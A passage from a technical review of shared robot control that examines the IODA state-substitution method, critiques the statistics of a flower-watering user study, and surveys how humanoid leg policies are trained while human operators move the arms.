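The error would also persist. As the arm moves along a one-metre bed, its position changes the distances by less than a metre, too little to offset the 7 degrees between A and B. B remains the nearest state for as long as Sally keeps the cup tilted. The policy gets the same input and so produces the same speed at every step, and the arm carries on past the end of the bed.

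The usual remedy is to divide each component by how much it varies in the data, which makes the units irrelevant, but it doesn't help here. Suppose position varies by about 0.30 metres in the watched rollouts and tilt by about 4 degrees. A is then 55/4 = 13.75 away, and B is 0.40/0.30 + 48/4 = 13.33 away, so B is still closer. Because the cup hardly ever tilts in the rollouts, each degree of tilt adds a lot to the distance. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how components vary together. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses it in a baseline monitor to compare a robot's observations with those from successful runs. With these numbers, and no correlation between position and tilt, B is closer by that measure too.

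A is the better match because Sally changed the tilt on purpose, so a difference in tilt should hardly count. A designer could leave the user's axis, and everything that moves with it, out of the search. A would then be at distance 0 and B at 0.40, whatever unit is used for angles. Neither Tufts paper tries this or gives the units or scaling for the arm's state.

*Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that plain similarity can mislead. Its method also replaces unfamiliar observations with familiar ones, but it takes the familiar ones from the training data, and no person controls an axis. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep organic rubbish in one direction and recyclable rubbish in another. The policy had trained on sweets and crumpled paper, and the researchers gave it crisps, a napkin and drawing pins.

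When the program chose substitutes by overall similarity, the arm swept the new objects correctly in only about a third of runs, both with the policy's own image representation (33.34%) and with a general vision model's (36.67%). Both versions failed every time at a second task, putting a new object in a mug. The full method lets an expert specify which objects correspond, for example that a pencil should count as a pen. With these hints, the success rate on new objects was 76 percentage points above the plain policy's in both tasks. The tests used ten runs per object, in scenes that differed from training only in objects and background, but the gap suggests that a good substitute depends on what matters for the task, which a distance between states doesn't capture.

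The search could also delay the robot if the distance calculations are slow, as Sheidlower and colleagues warn. With 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps and 10 numbers per state, one search needs a million subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do well within a tenth of a second. Camera images take longer to compare because each has hundreds of thousands of numbers. Gupta and colleagues have to segment every image they compare, so they first narrow the search to one observation per recorded run, the one in which the arm's pose was most similar to its current pose.

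### Jumps at the boundary

IODA switches between two inputs, so the policy's output can jump when the detector's classification changes. Suppose the detector's threshold is a tilt of 20 degrees. At 19 degrees the policy acts on the real state and slows the arm to 2 centimetres a second. One step later, at 22 degrees, it acts as if the cup were level and moves the arm at 10 centimetres a second. If Sally holds the cup near 20 degrees, the arm alternates between the two speeds, and some of her plants get five times as much water as others.

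Engineers have standard ways to keep a switch like this from flipping back and forth. The substitution could start at 20 degrees and end only when the cup is back below 10. The detector could also average its score over several steps, as the one in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* does, though at ten steps a second a five-step average can delay the switch by up to half a second. The search can also cause jumps, because it may pick its match from one rollout now and from another a moment later. Gupta and colleagues smooth the motion by averaging several of the best matches, but only once the matches agree on what to do, because averaging a path to the left of a flowerpot with one to the right would steer the robot into it.

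The policy's unwanted response may also begin well before the boundary. A full cup starts to pour at a small tilt, say 15 degrees. If the policy stops the arm there and the detector reacts only at 20 degrees, IODA never activates, and Sally still ends up with a drenched flower. A lower threshold would help, but the policy would then act on substitutes during more of its normal work. It would lose the small differences between the real state and the watched one, which it needs to steer accurately.

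*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) describes a robot controller that consists entirely of a lookup table. The controller finds the stored observation most similar to the current one and replays the motion recorded after it. If no stored observation is similar enough, the robot switches to a safe fallback. IODA, by contrast, uses the lookup when the robot is somewhere unfamiliar.

### What the substitution hides

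The main objection to IODA follows from that difference. An unusual state may justify different behavior, but the substitution removes from the policy's input the information that justifies it.

In the earlier case of an accidental bump, Sally's sleeve catches the control while the arm is carrying hot tea, and the cup tips. The policy alone would stop, but IODA has it act as if the cup were level, so the arm keeps going and spreads the tea along the table. The nearest watched state can be the same here as in the watering case, so IODA can't distinguish the two cases any better than the policy can.

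The problem goes beyond tilt, because IODA replaces the entire state. If the state includes the positions of obstacles and a child reaches across the flower bed, the nearest watched state probably has no hand in it. The policy then computes a path as if the way were clear. This can happen even if Sally doesn't turn the wrist, because a hand that never appeared in the watched rollouts can make a state unfamiliar by itself. Similarly, if something knocks the arm 5 centimetres sideways during a pour, the policy may receive a state in which the arm is still on its path, in which case it won't correct the error.

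If the designer replaced only the numbers that Sally's command affects, such as the wrist angle and the tilt, the hand and the sideways error would stay in the policy's input. The designer would have to replace all the related numbers together, or the policy might receive numbers describing a wrist at 60 degrees holding a level cup, which no real robot could produce. This variant is untested, and it would not help with the tea.

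The simulation contains the conflict too. One of its policies learned to return to the workspace before doing anything else. A designer might train such a rule to keep the robot away from a table edge or a person outside the workspace, but IODA counts as a success in the simulation because it cancels the rule.

Sheidlower and colleagues argue instead that a "failure" in training is only a failure at the task the designer had in mind. Spilling, for example, is a failure when the robot is making a delivery, but it is what the user wants when watering a flower bed. They also mention driving, where hitting an obstacle may avoid a worse accident. They want to give people tools to freely modify what the robot does, rather than try to model each user's goals. On this view, Sally's commands should take priority over a penalty that someone chose in a laboratory.

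The argument is convincing for penalties that encode a preference, such as keeping the floor dry. It is much weaker for hazards that Sally can't see or that threaten somebody else. It also assumes that she can take responsibility, but in partitioned control she moves only the wrist, so she can't steer the arm away if it heads for a child's hand.

A trained policy mixes preferences and precautions in one network, and IODA can't cancel one without the other. A designer can avoid part of this problem by keeping the precautions outside the network. For example, a collision check that reads the real sensors and limits the executed action still works when the policy receives an imagined state. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter of this kind for motorsport drivers, which changes their commands as little and as smoothly as it can. In its experiments, drivers were safer and more satisfied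 than without help, and they felt more in control than with a conventional filter that steps in abruptly at the last moment. Such a filter could protect the child from Sally's arm. It could prevent the tea accident only if its designer had listed spilling as a hazard, and then it would also stop Sally from watering the flowers.

### Stopping, going back or asking

Other methods treat an unfamiliar state as something to leave or avoid. The simplest response is to stop, which *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses as a last resort. Its filter tries to keep the robot out of states where its predictions are uncertain, and halts the robot if the uncertainty stays too high. The method assumes that the robot starts from a familiar state, and can be less reliable otherwise. In partitioned control, stopping the policy's axes also leaves the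 user's axis running, so if Sally's cup is already pouring when the arm halts, it keeps pouring. The Tufts study with real users included stopping as one of its conditions.

A robot can also return to states similar to those in its training data. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses the distance to the nearest training example much as IODA does, but it changes the robot's motion and leaves the policy's input unaltered. When the distance exceeds a threshold, a second network predicts where the policy's planned actions would lead, and the method adjusts those actions to bring the robot closer to the training examples. The same distance triggers and guides the correction, so the two steps can't rely on conflicting measures of familiarity, as they might with Deep SVDD and the L1 distance.

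At the start of one test, the cup the robot was supposed to pick up was outside its wrist camera's view. The plain policy moved the robot further in the wrong direction until a joint reached its limit, while the corrected policy tilted the camera down, found the cup and finished the task. On a belt assembly task, the success rate over 40 runs rose from 55% to 75%. Sun and Song say the method handles only short deviations close to the training examples.

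For Sally, going back to familiar states would mean levelling the cup, which she doesn't want. In the earlier four-axis example, the policy couldn't do this because she controls the only axis that tilts the cup. On an arm with more joints, the policy might turn another joint the opposite way, and she would have to work against the robot.

*InFeR* (2025) describes a navigating robot that backtracks through states known to be safe or turns away from whatever looks unfamiliar. If several attempts fail, it halts and requests human help. Backtracking makes sense for a robot that has driven into an unknown corridor, but an arm that retraced its path with a tilted cup would pour water on the same plants again.

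All of these methods, like most recent work on recovery, assume that the robot should return to its original job. *ReCoVLA* (2026) tested robots on objects that differed from those in training, such as a tomato in place of a pumpkin. Adding recovery behaviour raised the average success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Based on their RoboRecover tests, Li and colleagues suspect that varied training data and an explicit division of the task into steps help a policy estimate how much of the job is done. None of this helps a robot detect that Sally has started a different job.

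| Response | Sally pours on purpose | Her sleeve tips hot tea |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a familiar state (IODA) | Water spreads along the bed | Tea spreads along the table |
| Stop | One flower gets all the water | Tea lands in one place |
| Return to familiar states | The arm tries to level the cup, against her wishes | The arm tries to level the cup, as she would want |
| Backtrack | Some plants get water twice | Tea lands on the same spots twice |

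No row has a good outcome in both columns. A better detector or a better distance wouldn't change that, because the robot's state can be identical in the two cases, so the robot needs information from Sally to tell them apart.

Gupta and colleagues' robot asks for such information when its best matches call for different actions, which happened up to about five times per run on average. They concede that novices may find it hard to answer, because the expert has to describe how the objects correspond. Sally could answer more simply by holding down a button while she means to pour, and IODA would run only while she pressed it. If her sleeve caught the wrist control, she wouldn't be pressing the button, and the arm would stop as it learned to.

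## What happened when people tried it?

For the 2024 Tufts user study, Sheidlower and colleagues built a real version of Sally's flower bed and compared how well 18 people watered it with three versions of the robot. Everyone tipped the cup on purpose, so the study didn't test whether the arm could distinguish a deliberate pour from an accidental one.

### The flower-watering task

The robot was a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm placed between two tables. Participants practised at one table. The other held the flower bed, made up of five containers, each on a scale. Small beads took the place of water. The cup-carrying policy, trained with SAC, moved the cup from one end of the bed to the other while the participant controlled the roll of the wrist.

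Each person first practised steering the arm for up to three minutes with an empty cup. They could move the hand in three directions and roll the wrist, which turned at the same speed as in the real task. They then watched the arm carry a cup of beads to three places without spilling any. Finally, they took control of the wrist and tried to fill the five containers as evenly as possible with as many of the beads as possible. A trial ended when the arm reached its goal or after 60 seconds, and everyone had one trial with each version of the robot.

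In one version, the carrying policy ran unaltered. Another added a rule that paused the arm's travel while beads were falling. The third used IODA, with a detector that the researchers had trained on recorded runs of the policy. They balanced the order of the three versions across participants. They predicted that IODA would rank first on both expectations and performance, followed by the stopping rule and then the unaltered policy.

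### Scoring a pour

The aim was 68 grams of beads in each container. The *pour error* adds up how far each container falls short of that:

$$\phi=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max(68-b_i,\,0)$$

Here $b_i$ is the weight of beads in container $i$. An overfull container adds nothing to the error, because its extra beads are already counted as missing from another container. Five full containers hold 340 grams in total, so the error can range from 0 to 340 grams.

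| Grams in the five containers | Pour error |
|---|---|
| 68, 68, 68, 68, 68 | 0 g |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 8 × 5 = 40 g |
| 200, 100, 40, 0, 0 | 28 + 68 + 68 = 164 g |
| 35, 35, 35, 35, 35 | 33 × 5 = 165 g |
| 340, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 68 × 4 = 272 g |

The score counts uneven pouring and wasted beads the same way. Someone who overwaters one flower and leaves two dry gets 164 grams, and someone who gives every flower half of what it needs gets 165, though a gardener would probably prefer the second result.

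### Results

After each trial, participants rated on five-point scales how well the robot's behaviour had matched their expectations and how much it had surprised them. The ranking was as predicted, with IODA matching expectations best and surprising participants least. IODA also had the lowest pour error.

| Comparison | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Met expectations: IODA better than unaltered policy | about 0 | over 10,000 |
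| Met expectations: IODA better than stopping | 0.0064 | 7.05 |
| Met expectations: stopping better than unaltered policy | 0.0099 | 5.035 |
| Pour error: IODA lower than unaltered policy | about 0 | over 10,000 |
| Pour error: IODA lower than stopping | 0.020 | 2.974 |

IODA's advantage over the unaltered policy is beyond reasonable doubt, but its advantage over stopping is much less certain. A Bayes factor of 2.974 would raise the probability of a difference from 50% to about 75%. With 18 scores on each side, a p-value of 0.020 corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5. IODA's real advantage in accuracy over stopping could therefore be anywhere from very small to very large.

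IODA was also significantly faster. With the stopping rule, a person has to tip the cup, level it so the arm moves on, and tip it again over the next container. Many participants said they figured this out by trial and error, but Sheidlower and colleagues note that even an expert would need more time with the stopping rule than with IODA.

The unaltered policy did worst largely because turning the wrist sent the arm away from the participant and from the centre of the flower bed. Five of the 18 participants found a way to use this movement. They waited until the cup was almost at the far end before turning the wrist, and the arm then travelled back across the bed while the beads poured out. Working this out took most of the 60 seconds.

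The researchers attribute the odd motion to states unlike those the policy normally encountered. However, five people could exploit the motion, so it must have been fairly repeatable. That would also fit a response learned from the penalty for spilling, and the study did not test which explanation is correct.

### How much do the statistics show?

Every participant used all three versions, but Sheidlower and colleagues analysed the results with t-tests for independent samples, as if 54 different people had each used one. A paired test compares each person's score in one condition with the same person's score in another. If the scores are equally spread out in both conditions, the two tests are related by

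$$t_{\text{paired}}=\frac{t_{\text{independent}}}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two scores. For the difference in pour error between IODA and stopping, the independent t-value is about 2.44. This is what a paired test would give for different values of $\rho$:

| Correlation between a person's two scores | Paired t-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.45 | about 0.003 |
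| 0 | 2.44 | about 0.026 |
| −0.3 | 2.14 | about 0.047 |

People with steady hands should do well in every condition, which makes the correlation positive. In that case the published test understates the evidence for IODA. But if people improve from one trial to the next, they will tend to do worse with whichever of stopping and IODA they used first, which lowers the correlation. The choice of test therefore doesn't necessarily favour IODA, but it leaves the strength of the evidence unclear.

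In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, published a few months before the flower study, two of the same researchers mostly used paired tests (Aronson and Short, 2024). They also corrected several of their results for multiple comparisons, since running many tests will produce some low p-values by chance. The flower study mentions no such correction. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which would turn 0.020 into 0.06 for the three possible pairs of conditions. The less strict Holm method, which Aronson and Short used, would give at most 0.04.

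Order also matters because, by their second trial, participants had seen what the arm did when they tipped the cup, and those who began with the unaltered policy had seen it veer off. Only the first trials, about a third of the total, tested expectations that came only from watching the arm carry cups. Because the order was balanced, only about six people used each version first. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that order probably influenced the ratings.

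The ratings also came after each trial, so they show whether people felt the robot had done what they expected, but not what they had expected beforehand. A more direct test would be to stop the arm just as the cup tips and have people point to where they expect it to go next.

### Does meeting expectations make people pour better?

Sheidlower and colleagues also report that low pour error correlated strongly with met expectations and with low surprise. They take this as support for the idea behind IODA, that people perform better when the robot behaves as they expect.

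The correlations are for partitioned control as a whole, so they mix three versions of the robot that differed in other ways. This can produce a correlation even if expectations have no effect on pouring. Take three people with made-up scores:

| | Expectation ratings (1 to 5) | Pour errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered policy | 1, 2, 3 | 200, 180, 200 g |
| Stopping | 2, 3, 4 | 120, 100, 120 g |
| IODA | 3, 4, 5 | 80, 60, 80 g |

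Within each version, the correlation between error and people's ratings of how well the arm met their expectations is exactly zero, so people whose expectations were better met did not pour more accurately. Across all nine trials, the correlation is −0.68, because the unaltered policy both surprises people and carries the cup away from the containers. An arm that veers off the flower bed will spill beads in the wrong place even if the user expects it to veer.

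People's performance could also have affected how they judged the robot, rather than the reverse. Someone who has just poured most of the beads into one container may conclude that the robot didn't behave as expected, and someone who did well may judge it more generously.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what people expect while keeping the robot the same. For example, researchers could tell half of the participants before their first trial that the arm stops whenever beads fall. If that half pours more evenly than the other, expectations make a difference. The participants who figured out the stopping rule suggest that knowing it would help, but they were also learning how to operate the robot.

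### What the study leaves open

Pouring evenly over five containers in a line is an almost ideal task for IODA, which keeps the arm on roughly its original path when the wrist turns. If the arm moves at a steady speed, the user only has to keep the flow steady. Stopping the arm might have worked best if the task had been to fill one container. The result shows that IODA helps when the user wants the arm to continue its original motion.

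A much simpler method might do that equally well. The researchers could have recorded the arm's normal path and replayed it with the participant's roll added, whatever the state of the cup. This would need no detector and no search for similar states. Without this comparison, the study can't show whether IODA helps by choosing a suitable state for the policy or simply by stopping the policy from reacting to the tilt. IODA should be more flexible than a recording, because the policy can still carry the cup to different destinations, but the flower-bed task didn't require that.

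The study also compares three forms of partitioned control only with each other, so we don't know whether participants would have done better by steering the whole arm themselves or by taking turns with the policy. Two later studies compared other kinds of shared control with both manual control and full autonomy. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025) had 23 participants. *SAPS* (2026) had 14, and tested a system that blends a person's commands with those of a pretrained policy.

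Thirteen of the 18 participants in the flower study were between 18 and 24, and only one was over 35. Two called themselves robot experts, and the rest had at least encountered a robot such as a Roomba vacuum cleaner. They had only a few minutes' experience with their arm. Sally has more experience with hers, which could make her expectations more accurate or make a strange movement more startling.

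No published replication of the flower study is known as of late 2026, and newer user studies with learned policies mostly examine blending or correction. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), for example, 14 non-experts used two methods to correct a robot's learned policy. That study measured opinions with groups of related questions and checked how consistently people answered within each group. The flower study used only one question about expectations and one about surprise, so its ratings are more sensitive to how each person read the question.

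### Getting better with practice

Most participants in the flower study wanted another try, whichever version they had used, partly because they thought they would do better now that they knew what to expect. Sheidlower and colleagues justify allowing only one attempt by saying that people often want a new task to work the first time. A single attempt is the right test for Sally's first time watering her flowers, but she will probably do it more than once.

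People steer differently when a machine shares control. Aronson and Short had 24 people pop bubbles on a screen with a fast, hard-to-steer ball under three levels of assistance. When the computer supplied half of the motion, 10 of the 24 described steering in a general direction and leaving the rest to the computer, compared with 3 when they had full control. When the computer supplied all of the motion and used their key presses only to guess which bubble they wanted, 10 described pressing keys more or less at random.

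In a second experiment, 30 people tried to pick up a cup of sweets with a robot arm while the assistance pulled the arm towards places where there was no cup. They succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. They could only have succeeded by learning to compensate for the pull.

But the improvement over those eight attempts was small. The attempts came in two sets of four, and Aronson and Short compared the first two of each set with the last two. On average, people succeeded 0.3 more times out of four in the later attempts. Thirteen did better, thirteen did the same and four did worse. The sets themselves are hard to compare because the difficulty of the second depended on how well a person had done in the first. Nine people had exactly two successes in the first set and got the same difficulty again. Together they succeeded 18 times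 out of 36 in the first set and 16 out of 36 in the second, though the false targets had also moved.

The clearest gains come from a system that divides control much as partitioned control does, although its makers don't use that name. *One Body, Two Minds* (Koczy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robotic hand worn on the forearm. The wearer moves it close to an object, and a policy then closes the fingers. The policy learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The wearer nods to operate the tool in the hand and shakes their head to let go. In the study, 44 people did each of five tasks, such as drilling a hole and scooping ice cream, three times.

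| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for all five jobs | 306.1 s | 251.3 s | 234.8 s |
| Jobs completed successfully | 84.5% | 88.2% | 89.1% |

People were 23.3% faster in the third trial than in the first, and more than three quarters of that gain came by the second. Neither the gain from the second trial to the third nor the rise in success was significant. Some of the speed must have come from getting used to the tasks, and no group did them without the robotic hand for comparison.

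Koczy and colleagues also rotated three versions of the policy among the participants. Average times with the fastest and slowest versions differed by 31 seconds, which was not significant, while practice saved 71 seconds. But participants completed 93.6% of the jobs with the best version and about 84% with the other two, a larger difference than practice made.

If people learn to use a cup-carrying arm just as quickly, a single trial per version measures them at their slowest and least accurate. Some studies of shared control include practice to allow for this. In *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024), 14 people placed a disc on a post with help from different assistants, and could practise three times with each. Participants in the flower study practised only direct steering, so they first shared the arm with the policy in the measured trial.

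Practice would probably reduce IODA's accuracy lead over stopping, because stopping follows a simple rule that many people discovered within a minute. IODA's speed lead should last, because with stopping the arm has to wait whenever beads fall. Practice would also weaken the reason for imitating the rollouts a user has watched. After ten afternoons of watering, Sally would care more that the arm responded to a tilted cup the same way each time than that it moved as it does with a level one.

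## Can a policy be trained to work with a person on the other axes?

Sally took over the wrist from a cup-carrying policy that had commanded it throughout training. A designer who knows in advance which axes a person will control can instead train a policy to command only the others. This is now a common way to prepare humanoid robots for teleoperation. The person moves the arms, and the policy commands only the legs and sometimes the waist. During training, a program moves the simulated arms roughly as a person might.

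In the papers on these robots, this arrangement is called decoupled control or "Lower-RL-Upper-IK" rather than partitioned control. RL is reinforcement learning, and IK is inverse kinematics, the calculation that turns a desired hand position into joint angles. The arrangement still fits the definition of partitioned control, because the person and the policy command different joints at the same time. For the policy, the arms' movement is *exogenous motion*, meaning motion of joints the policy doesn't command, whatever the source.

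This kind of training removes some causes of misbehaviour. The policy has no outputs for the arms, so the robot never discards part of the policy's action, and the record of the previous action is always accurate. The policy also can't learn to rely on arm movements of its own. But a person may still move the arms in ways that the training didn't include, or too suddenly for the legs to react.

### Predicting the arms

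*Mobile-TeleVision* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in detail. The operator wears a headset that tracks their head and hands, and the robot's upper body copies their movements. The operator also gives walking commands with foot pedals, or a second person gives them with a joystick. A policy trained with PPO turns these commands into motion of the 12 leg joints.

Each training run starts with a random choice from a set of recorded human motions, adapted to the robot's joints. The simulator plays the recording on the upper body while the policy tries to walk as commanded. A beginner would fall over at the first big swing of the arms, so the motions start small:

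$$q = q_0 + \alpha\,(q_{\text{target}} - q_0)$$

Here $q_0$ is the default pose, $q_{\text{target}}$ is the recorded one, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the motion the robot makes. If a recording raises the shoulder from 0 to 1.5 radians, the robot's shoulder rises by 0.3 radians at $\alpha$ = 0.2. Every recording has its own $\alpha$, which goes up by 0.05 when the robot stays on its feet for at least 90% of the run and otherwise goes down by 0.01.

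These unequal steps make the schedule quite aggressive. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, the average change per run is

$$0.05p - 0.01(1-p) = 0.06p - 0.01$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one sixth. The motions therefore keep growing, on average, even if the robot fails four times out of five.

The policy also receives a prediction of the arm motion. A separate network, a conditional variational autoencoder, learns from the recordings how movements usually continue. During training, one part compresses a second of past motion and the second that follows into 64 numbers, and another part reconstructs the following second from those numbers and the past motion. A third part learns to estimate the 64 numbers from the past motion alone. Only this third part runs on the robot, because the future motion isn't available there, and its estimate of the 64 numbers goes to the leg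 policy. The policy can then brace the robot for an arm swing that has already begun, but it can't anticipate a change in the operator's intention from the last second of motion.

Lu and colleagues tested both additions in simulation on the Unitree H1 and Fourier GR1 robots, and compared their system with ExBody, an earlier method in which a learned policy also controls the arms. The balance error below is based on the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body, and lower numbers are better throughout.

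| | H1: balance error | H1: speed error | GR1: balance error | GR1: speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.301 | 0.01296 | 0.420 | 0.00409 |
| Without the prediction | 1.585 | 0.01349 | 0.442 | 0.00393 |
| Without the gradual increase | 1.597 | 0.01481 | 0.546 | 0.00424 |
| ExBody | 1.367 | 0.00784 | 0.835 | 0.00978 |

On the H1, removing either addition made the robot balance worse than ExBody. With both, it balanced slightly better than ExBody, but its speed-tracking error was 65% higher. On the GR1, it followed the commanded speed much better than ExBody did, so dividing the body doesn't necessarily make speed tracking less accurate. (Lu and colleagues had to write their own version of ExBody for the GR1, and it may not match the original.) The prediction mattered much less on the GR1, but the gradual increase helped on both robots.

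A real H1 was pushed ten times in each condition. When standing, it recovered in 4.46 seconds with the prediction and 5.38 seconds without it. The prediction made hardly any difference when the robot was walking.

### Which arm motions to practise

*HOMIE* (Ben, Jia and colleagues, 2025) trains its leg policy with random arm poses instead of recordings of people, which are expensive and contain only the motions those people made. The operator wears a pair of exoskeleton arms with the same joints as the robot's, so the robot can copy the joint angles without inverse kinematics. Pedals set the speed, turning rate and torso height. The controls cost about $500 in total.

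A ratio $\rho$ determines how far the arms may move in training. It starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 each time the policy tracks the commanded speed well enough, until it reaches 1. The program then draws a limit $\rho'$ from

$$p(\rho'\mid\rho)=\frac{20(1-\rho)\,e^{-20(1-\rho)\rho'}}{1-e^{-20(1-\rho)}}$$

and samples an arm motion within that limit. This keeps large motions rare until late in training. When $\rho$ is 0.5, the average limit is still only about a tenth of the full range. At 0.9 it is about a third, and it approaches a half at the end.

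In *AMO* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the same training method was run with recorded and with random arm motions on a simulated Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid with 29 joints. These are the errors while walking:

| | Recorded arm motion | Random arm motion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.178 | 0.260 |
| Torso height | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Torso pitch (leaning forward or back) | 0.152 | 0.184 |
| Torso roll (leaning sideways) | 0.074 | 0.079 |
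| Torso yaw (turning) | 0.154 | 0.120 |

The policy trained on recorded motion did better on everything except yaw, and the pattern was the same while standing. Li and colleagues suggest that random arm movements may have led the robot to explore more postures, which would help it turn. If the test also used recorded motions, the policy trained on recordings had an advantage because it had practised them. The policy trained on random movements might work better for an operator who reaches behind the robot's back.

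In *CWI*, Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026) also favour recordings, arguing that policies trained only on sampled commands rarely earn useful rewards and need carefully tuned schedules, especially for the upper body. This objection is stronger for a policy that must learn to move the arms than for one that only has to stay upright while a person moves them.

The test for moving on to harder motions can also pass a policy too early. In a different part of his humanoid project, Bora had a policy practise lifting one leg and raised the difficulty whenever the average error over ten joints was low enough. The difficulty went up seven times, as fast as the rules allowed, while the robot kept both feet on the ground. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, but the average over all ten joints was still low enough to pass. A threshold on speed tracking, like the one in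 HOMIE, could similarly let a policy advance while it still falls over in a few arm poses. Lu and colleagues' test does count falls, but a policy can fall very often and still pass.

### What the policy can observe

Moving the arms in training helps much less if the policy can't tell where they are. Take the game in which two components earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and suppose that in training a partner plays L or R on the first component with equal probability. A policy that receives no information about the partner can't average more than 0.5, however long it trains. If the partner keeps each choice for ten steps and the policy observes the previous step, it has to guess only once in ten steps, and it averages

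$$\frac{0.5+9}{10}=0.95$$

Arms resemble this slower partner. At fifty steps a second, an arm's current position and speed are a good guide to where it will be one step later.

With Bora's fixed-arm policy, the robot fell when one arm was held out. To fix this, he has a program move the arms and neck during training, through rest poses, sequences at varying speeds and random poses, with smooth transitions throughout. The policy observes the positions and speeds of these joints but not the command that drives them, so it gets the same input whether an operator, a script or another controller produces a given arm motion.

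The first version trained this way already had moving arms. After a later stage added fast arm sequences, the robot's peak tilt during the fastest sequence fell from 0.34 to 0.21, and its drift across the floor fell from 37 to 14 centimetres. This compares successive training stages, and the later policy had also trained for longer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fast sequences or of hiding the command. Like the rest of the project's results, these come from one training run in simulation.

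Hiding the command from the policy also has a drawback. The command usually arrives slightly before the arm moves, so a policy that received it could start shifting the robot's weight earlier. In AMO, the leg policy observes the last position targets of all the joints, including the arms. It was trained with these targets, so they don't create the contradiction that arises when a person takes over an axis the policy used to command. But if another controller later sends targets in a different pattern, that input may differ from what the policy saw in training, even when the arm movements are similar.

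### When the hands carry something

An operator who picks up a box changes the forces on the legs, even if the arms follow a path from the training data. *HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated G1. The arms played recorded motions while forces of 10 to 50 newtons pulled on each hand, and the robot had to follow changing walking commands. The table gives the error in following those commands.

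| | Weakest force | Middle force | Strongest force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg policy with a fixed upper body | 0.52 | Failed | Failed |
| Leg policy, arms simply follow their targets | 0.32 | 0.53 | 1.52 |
| The same division, with force training | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Arm and leg policies, without force training | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Arm and leg policies, with force training | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

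The second row divides control as HOMIE does. This works well when the forces are small. At the strongest force, the error is three times the largest speed or turning rate commanded in the test (0.5 for each), so the robot is no longer following commands. Force training halves this error without changing how control is divided, but it makes the robot less accurate when the force is small.

A test on a real G1 fits that pattern. With a one-kilogram weight in each hand, which pulls with about 10 newtons, the speed error was 0.50 for the plain division, 0.57 for the version with force training, and 0.41 for the full system. Training for heavy loads may therefore make the robot slightly worse at carrying light ones.

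The full system relaxes the strict division. A second policy adjusts the operator's arm targets:

$$q_{\text{arm}} = q_{\text{operator}} + \delta,\qquad |\delta|\le\Delta$$

The correction $\delta$ cannot exceed the limit $\Delta$, so the person still largely determines what the arms do. Dong and colleagues limited the correction so that the two policies wouldn't destabilise each other during training.

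The arms need help because an ordinary position controller lets them sag. It works like a spring, applying force only when the joint is away from its target. Suppose an elbow holds 1.2 kilograms at a distance of 30 centimetres, which takes a torque of about 3.5 newton-metres. If the controller supplies 40 newton-metres per radian of error, the elbow settles about 0.09 radians, or 5 degrees, below the angle the operator asked for. The leg policy can't correct this, because the elbow isn't one of its joints.

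*FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a real G1 walking with 1.2 kilograms in each hand. It compared the strict division with a single whole-body policy and with its own pair of policies, one for the arms and one for the legs. All three had trained with forces on the hands.

| | Arm error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Leg policy only, arms follow their targets | 1.81 | 0.40 |
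| One policy for the whole body | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Arm policy and leg policy trained together | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The legs coped just as well under the strict division as with two policies, and the designs differed only in the arms. With two policies, the operator's joint angles are instructions to the arm policy, which can push harder when a load pulls the arm down. The operator no longer controls those axes directly, but the arm reaches the intended angle more accurately because the policy is trained to reach the angle the operator commands.

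The training forces also have to be ones the robot can resist. If a pull is too strong for the wrist motors, no action could counter it, so the policy learns little. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the largest force the joints can withstand in each pose and keep the training forces below it. When they ignored these limits, the arm error under strong forces rose from 0.36 to 0.61 in simulation.

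A walking robot's torso also bobs up and down, moving the hands with it. In *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a third policy shifts the commanded hand position to cancel the vertical part of this movement. The arm and leg policies train separately. The leg policy doesn't observe the arm joints, but it does observe how the body turns and leans, so it can react once a load has started to tip the robot. A G1 using this system walked with a 4-kilogram object and pushed and pulled a cart with a total load of 112.8 kilograms. The leg policy evidently doesn't need to observe the arms directly for every task, but the design differs from the others in too many ways to show how much doing so would have helped.

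FALCON trains its leg policy with forces on the hands only, and Zhang and colleagues say that it may struggle with contact elsewhere on the body and with twisting loads, such as those from handles. But operators also want to use the rest of the body, which this training doesn't cover. *Compositional Humanoid Manipulation through Isomorphic Teleoperation and Independent Skill Routing* (2026), for example, describes an exoskeleton that lets them hug an object to the robot's chest or hold it under an arm.

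### The person moves the arm and a controller moves the fingers

Control of an arm and its hand can be divided in the same way. The worn robotic hand in *One Body, Two Minds* is an example, although its policy was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

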